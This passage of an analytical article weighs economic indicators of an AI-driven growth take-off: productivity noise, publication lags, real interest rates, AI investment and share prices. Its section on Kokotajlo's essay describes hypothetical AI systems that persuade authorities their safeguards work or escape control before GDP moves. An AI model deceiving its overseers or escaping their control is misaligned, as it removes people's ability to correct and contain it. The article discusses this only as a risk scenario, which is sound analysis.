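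But a hiring cycle could produce the same figures. Suppose a company took on about 5 percent more staff than it needed during a boom. If it then let the extra workers leave over two years without losing any output, its productivity would rise by about 2.5 percent a year. The gains would stop once the extra workers had gone. Statisticians calculate productivity by dividing output by hours worked, so the productivity figures already reflect slow hiring, and it can't count as separate evidence that AI caused the increase.

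The investment boom could also explain the gains in labour productivity. Extra equipment and software raise labour productivity but not total factor productivity (TFP), and in July the Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no break in TFP growth.

The timing is another reason for caution, because the improvement on the 2010s covers the whole period since the end of 2019, and generative AI wasn't widely available until the end of 2022. Growth was also uneven during 2025, and GDP rose at an annual rate of only 0.5 percent in the last quarter. Brynjolfsson could still be right that AI has begun to help, but it probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because the gap between exposed and unexposed sectors has been steady.

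If the productivity gains come from a hiring cycle, productivity growth should slow when companies start to hire again. If they come from investment, they should fade when spending on equipment stops rising. If they come from using AI, productivity should keep rising in finance and professional services, and rise faster there than in construction and hospitality.

### Comparison with the predicted order

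Soto and colleagues expect suppliers of AI to grow before its users do, and the data fit the first stage of that sequence. The data also resemble the mid-1990s, when computer and chip makers were already growing very fast but gains in retail and wholesale had not yet appeared. However, computer prices were falling rapidly then, while scarce memory is now pushing them up.

There are only hints of the second stage, growth in software and office work. Information and professional services contributed strongly to growth in early 2026, but finance did not, and the productivity gap between the groups had not widened.

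Heavy industry is growing far more slowly than in Binder's model. Machinery would take about ten years to double at its latest growth rate and primary metals about 15, while in his scenarios both double within months. These figures aren't evidence against the model, because it describes an economy where machines already do all the work. But machinery's recent growth is slow enough that a recovery and some extra demand from data centres can explain it.

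## How early and how reliable could any warning be?

Official figures would show a very large rise in growth within months, but a rise of one percentage point could go undetected for a decade. Bond and share prices could move years earlier because they depend on what investors expect, but economists don't yet agree on whether AI should push interest rates up or down. Growth figures may also rise too late to serve as a warning if AI's most important effects come before it has spread through the economy.

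### Telling a take-off from noise

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. A month later it raised the figure to 4.9 percent, almost entirely because output was higher than first estimated. It revised manufacturing productivity down, from a rise of 0.3 percent to a fall of 0.5 percent.

How long such noise can hide a real change depends on how much growth normally varies from quarter to quarter. Assume, for illustration, that it has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and that each quarter is independent of the last. The average of n quarters then has a standard error of 3 ÷ √n. By a common rule of thumb, a change stands out from chance once it reaches two standard errors, which takes this many quarters:

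n = (2 × 3 ÷ rise in growth)²

| Lasting rise in growth | Quarters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 3 points | 4 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

The longer waits are underestimates. After 36 quarters, a one-point rise in growth has only an even chance of passing the test, and a four-in-five chance takes about 73 quarters, or 18 years. The formula also assumes that economists know the old growth rate exactly. If they have to estimate it from 100 earlier quarters, the wait for an even chance rises from 36 quarters to 57.

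Actual quarterly growth rates aren't independent either. If statisticians overestimate output in one quarter, growth in the next tends to look too low, so some errors cancel and the wait gets shorter. Booms and recessions last for several quarters, which makes the wait longer.

A quick test also produces false alarms. On the same assumptions, growth would be at least 6 points above average by chance in about one quarter out of 44. Someone who checked every quarter for five years would have a 37 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The 4.9 percent figure for the third quarter is 2.6 points above the average since the end of 2019, which is less than one standard deviation.

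Sector figures can give an earlier signal than total growth even when they are noisier. For example, a sector might make up 2 percent of the economy and have quarterly growth with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If its growth rises by 20 points, the sector's figures pass the test in one quarter. The same rise adds 0.4 points to total growth, which would take 225 quarters to detect.

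None of this shows what caused an acceleration. An economist at Oxford Economics told Marketplace that productivity was rising quickly because businesses had invested heavily in equipment and research, and because workers who changed jobs after the pandemic had since become good at their new jobs. More experienced staff would raise output per hour even without AI.

### Publication lags

The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to publish its first productivity estimate for the last quarter of 2026 on 4 February 2027, five weeks after the quarter ends. Figures for individual industries take longer, and some corrections take years. The manufacturing figures in the December release used revised benchmark data for 2022 and 2023 that came out only in November 2026.

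The table compares these delays with two possible growth rates: the usual threshold for explosive growth and Binder's main estimate for a fully automated economy.

| US series | Delay after the period ends | Growth meanwhile at 30 percent a year | Growth meanwhile if output doubles every 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | About 2 weeks | 1% | 2% |
| Labour productivity | About 5 weeks | 3% | 6% |
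| Output by industry | About 3 months | 7% | 16% |
| Benchmark data for factories in 2023 | Almost 3 years | 2.1-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Detailed input-output tables for 2017 | 9 years so far | 11-fold | 180-fold |

The publication delays for the monthly and quarterly series are tolerable even in a fast take-off. If growth rose by 10 percentage points on 1 January, the first-quarter productivity figures would probably show it in early May. In Binder's fastest case, physical output doubles every four to eight months, so it would grow by another 30 to 68 percent during the three months it takes to publish industry figures.

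Input-output tables, which economists need to calculate the network-adjusted capital share, are a bigger problem. Only the coarser tables come out every year, and they could easily miss a single narrow supply chain that had stopped using workers.

### Real interest rates

Investors can act on their expectations before official statistics are published. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation) would already be high if investors expected AI to transform the economy.

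The argument starts from how people divide their spending between now and later. Someone who expects to be much richer in 20 years has little reason to save, since an extra dollar will matter less then. If most people think this way, they save less and borrow more, and interest rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. In the simplest version of the theory:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. Chow and his co-authors set ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1. Growth of 1 percent then gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Economists' estimates of σ run from about 0.2 to 2, so the real rate at 30 percent growth could be from 16 percent to 151 percent.

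Fear of extinction has the same effect, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 5 percent chance of extinction each year would add about 5 points to ρ, and so to the interest rate. As evidence that people behave this way, Chow and his co-authors cite studies from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

Uncertainty works in the opposite direction. People save more when they might end up poorer, so the full formula subtracts a term that grows with the variance of growth:

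r = ρ + g ÷ σ − variance ÷ (2σ²)

Chow and his co-authors compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years, using data from up to 89 countries. In countries with inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In the larger sample, where they had to estimate real rates by subtracting inflation forecasts from nominal rates, the difference was only 0.2 points. When they looked at changes over time instead of levels, the average was 0.5 points.

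The direction of the relationship is consistent, but expected growth never explained more than 27 percent of the variation in rates, and usually explained well under 10 percent. The data also contain nothing like a take-off, so applying the results to growth of 30 percent means extrapolating far beyond the observed range.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They thought this meant that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong.

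A third possibility is that investors think a take-off could happen but probably won't. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that growth will jump from 1 percent to 30 percent 20 years from now. With the same values of ρ and σ, the real yield on a 30-year bond would rise only from 2.0 to 2.3 percent. It would be 4.1 percent if they saw a 50 percent chance and 11.7 percent if they were certain. Small probabilities have little effect on the yield because the bond keeps its full value if growth stays normal, and that outcome accounts for most of the price.

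In May 2026 the yield on 30-year US inflation-linked bonds was about 2.7 percent. In this example, that yield would be consistent with a 20 percent chance of a take-off if ρ were 1 percent, or with no chance at all if ρ were 1.7 percent. Real rates are therefore decent evidence that investors aren't confident that a take-off is coming, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance at zero or 20 percent.

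### Why rates might not rise

Interest rates might not rise even if people confidently expect rapid growth. Growth "is not really one thing", as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) puts it. Chow and his co-authors accept that if growth brings a stream of new products, an extra dollar might be worth as much to people in the future as it is now, however rich they become. People would then have no reason to save less today. The same is true if they care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours.

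Interest rates also depend on who gets the gains. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2 percent to 11 percent. Andrews and Farboodi, whose study is discussed below, explain that in models of this kind AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Maresca had earlier reached nearly the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that model, households race to build up wealth before AI arrives, because wealth will determine their share of what AI produces, and one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent.

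In the market evidence so far, long-term bond yields have fallen more than risen around AI releases. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around the 17 releases that coincided with an earlier median forecast for the arrival of general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus.

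The result is fairly strong when measured over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but over 30 days it loses statistical significance once Andrews and Farboodi correct for testing many bonds. In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. They also list explanations that don't depend on such pessimism. For example, good news about AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, or enrich wealthy households who save much of their income.

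Most of these models were closed, meaning that outsiders couldn't download them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) also studied open models, which anyone can use and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in the opposite direction after these releases. The total effect of AI news on bond yields may therefore be smaller than the first study suggests.

Someone who watched only the level of real interest rates might have raised the alarm already. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that estimates of the US natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by roughly a percentage point since 2020. But the changes in the natural rate within a day of 26 dates with major AI releases add up to a fall of about 0.3 points.

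Government deficits are the other popular explanation. Christensen and Rudebusch did the same for 52 pieces of news about the federal budget, which accounted for about a fifth of the rise. They call the rest a puzzle and suspect global causes, such as the retreat from free trade and open capital markets. They also acknowledge that investors may learn about AI gradually, from company results or from using it, and that a method based on release dates would then miss much of the effect.

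Other things move bond yields too. Ordinary bonds pay investors extra for the risk of inflation, and inflation-linked bonds pay extra because they are harder to trade. So the mild rating that Stanford's tracker gave to real interest rates in July is very weak evidence of a take-off. A real rate of 10 percent would be much stronger evidence, since deficits alone would be unlikely to produce it in a country that investors still trusted to repay its debts.

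### What AI investment implies

Technology companies also reveal their expectations through their spending. Wachter and Wachter use a simple calculation to estimate that AI-sector productivity would need to rise 2.7-fold for the biggest American firms to break even.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of this kind of capital wears out each year and that the firms were only replacing what they lost, so the firms must have owned about $620 billion of it. They put investment at $2,452 billion over the four years from 2024 to 2027. In their model, firms want capital in proportion to productivity. If productivity is multiplied by m, the firms replace a quarter of the old stock, expand to m times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

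2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m]

This gives m = 2.7. The largest part of the spending hasn't happened yet. The total includes $755 billion for 2026, which is mostly company guidance, and $1,090 billion for 2027, which no company has announced. If the firms spent half that amount in 2027, m would be 2.2. Wachter and Wachter also treat all the spending as real investment, although some of it has gone toward higher memory chip prices.

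The single jump in productivity would raise US output by about 5 percent by 2030. Wachter and Wachter get their higher figures, of up to 58 percent, by assuming that another jump of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty, not because investment data support it. Company spending is therefore evidence for the 5 percent figure, but provides little evidence about larger increases.

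Even the 5 percent depends on managers being right. Wachter and Wachter compare the danger of a bubble with the late 1990s, when firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. The companies may also be in a race in which each invests as if it will win most of the market, so most of the five could lose money even if all are acting sensibly given their hopes. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm, the required rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

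Their work also helps explain why interest rates have given so little warning. With moderate risk aversion, the safe real rate rises from 3.6 percent without AI to only 3.8 percent in their lowest scenario and 4.2 percent in their highest. The rise is small because the prospect of faster growth comes with so much uncertainty. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower the yield by another 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. If this is right, bond yields would barely move even if investors expected output to be more than 50 percent higher by 2030.

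### Share prices

Chow and his co-authors think the share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret than interest rates, even though they seem a more direct guide. The company that develops transformative AI might not be publicly traded. Governments might seize its profits, or the company might have promised to give them away. And if investors fear that AI will kill everyone, they have no reason to pay more for shares in the companies that build it.

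Faster growth can lower share prices if interest rates rise with it. A standard formula values a share at its yearly dividend divided by the gap between investors' required return and the growth rate of dividends. With a required return of 7 percent and growth of 2 percent, a share is worth 20 times its dividend. If growth rises to 5 percent but higher interest rates push the required return to 12 percent, the share is worth about 14 times its dividend.

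High prices may also reflect fear. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, describes investors who buy AI shares as insurance, because the shares would pay off if AI took away their other income. They would accept a high price for that protection even if they thought a take-off unlikely. (An AI system wrote everything in the paper except the preface, under Chen's direction.)

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, just as statisticians were raising their estimates of output and productivity for the third quarter. Investors may have lost confidence in the profits of AI companies, but competition could eliminate those profits by passing the gains on to customers. Productivity also kept growing quickly for years after the dot-com crash.

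### Could the decisive changes come before GDP moves?

All these indicators are meant to warn of faster growth, which Daniel Kokotajlo thinks may be the wrong thing to wait for. In his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could easily come years before world output accelerates.

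Faster growth and a loss of control would both result from advances in AI, but they might require different abilities and take different lengths of time. Companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms to speed up the world economy, and AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. A single AI system might be enough to gain political power, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. A system with harmful goals might only need to persuade the authorities that its safeguards worked, and some respected people would probably already be saying that they did.

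His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend and didn't clearly speed up until about 1850. Anyone waiting for growth to change would have noticed the shift in power about 150 years too late.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* said that world growth was already picking up by 1700 and that figures for individual countries would be more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth should accelerate there first, but he thought most of his argument still held. By the same reasoning, the fastest-growing industries should be a better measure than a whole country.

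Another reply is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some economic effect should come first. Kokotajlo answers that speeding up growth might require automating a large share of human tasks (his guess is about 30 percent), and that by then AI might also be able to do the few tasks that matter for taking power. But automating even 10 percent of tasks should produce visible changes in the affected industries, so his answer is a stronger objection to using GDP as a warning sign than to using sector data.

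Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects growth to rise in stages, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, which would be obvious. Kokotajlo describes two ways this warning could fail. Companies might adopt AI so slowly that much more powerful systems arrive first, and growth might then jump straight from 3 percent a year to 300 percent. Or a government might take over the country's main computing centres and build a system that is clever enough to escape control but, at $10,000 per hour of thought, too expensive to change the economy. In that case growth would still rise in stages, but only after the point of no return.

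Most sector indicators would also fail to give warning in the second story. The government would be using existing computers, so chip output and data centre construction might not change at all.

Kokotajlo claims only that the point of no return might come first, but that possibility means normal growth figures can't prove that AI is under control. He suggests that the stock-market value of leading AI projects would be a better guide than world output, although share prices have the problems described above.

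### AI that nobody sells

Kokotajlo also imagines a kind of cold war in which governments hoard the best AI and most research is not for sale. For commercial reasons, a company could likewise keep its best model for its own researchers.

GDP could fall even as AI research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory spends $6 billion a year running servers and sells the results to consumers for $10 billion. If it uses those servers for its own research instead, consumer spending on AI falls by $10 billion. Statisticians value the research at cost, so investment rises by at most $6 billion, and GDP falls by at least $4 billion.

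The physical inputs are harder to hide. A laboratory needs chips and electricity whether its models are used by customers or by its own staff. One possible sign is computing costs that rise much faster than sales, though a failing business would show the same pattern. Regular figures on how AI companies divide their computing between customers and research would help tell the two apart. Korinek and McKelvey had to assume an even split because they had no better figures.

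Investors might learn of AI advances before the public does. Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields began to fall some days before the average model release, and they noted that developers often give outside testers early access. This is only weak evidence that information leaks, and a secret government project would share much less with outsiders than a company preparing a launch.

### Comparing the indicators

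The lead times below are rough judgements, since nobody has yet observed a take-off driven by AI.

| Indicator | Possible lead over total growth | Causes of false alarms | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Up to decades | Deficits, inflation risk, global saving | A take-off that investors think unlikely, or that makes them save more |
| AI share prices | Years | Bubbles, buying as insurance | Gains at unlisted firms or among customers |
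| Investment in AI | One to several years | Bubbles, races, dearer chips | New uses of existing computers |
| Price of computing | Decades | Fast progress with little economic effect, as in the 1970s and 1980s | Progress hidden by shortages |
| Output of machinery and metals | Months to years | Recoveries, rearmament, data-centre building | Imported machines, growth led by software |
| Network-adjusted capital share | Perhaps years | Higher profit margins | Recent changes, because detailed tables are old |
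| Productivity in AI-using sectors | Little | Hiring cycles, new equipment | Better quality, AI used only in laboratories |
| GDP and total productivity | None | Quarterly noise, revisions | Small accelerations, Nvidia's foreign earnings |

The chance of a take-off after a positive reading depends partly on how likely one was beforehand. Suppose the chance of one starting in the next two years is 5 percent. If an indicator turns positive before 80 percent of take-offs, but also 20 percent of the time when none is coming, a positive reading would raise that chance to 17 percent. A positive reading from a second, equally reliable and independent indicator would raise it to 46 percent.

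However, these indicators overlap, as those in Stanford's tracker do. Investment in AI, share prices and chip output all rise when investors are enthusiastic. Productivity in elderly care or building repair depends much less on investor enthusiasm, so a sharp rise there would be far better independent confirmation, but it would probably come late.
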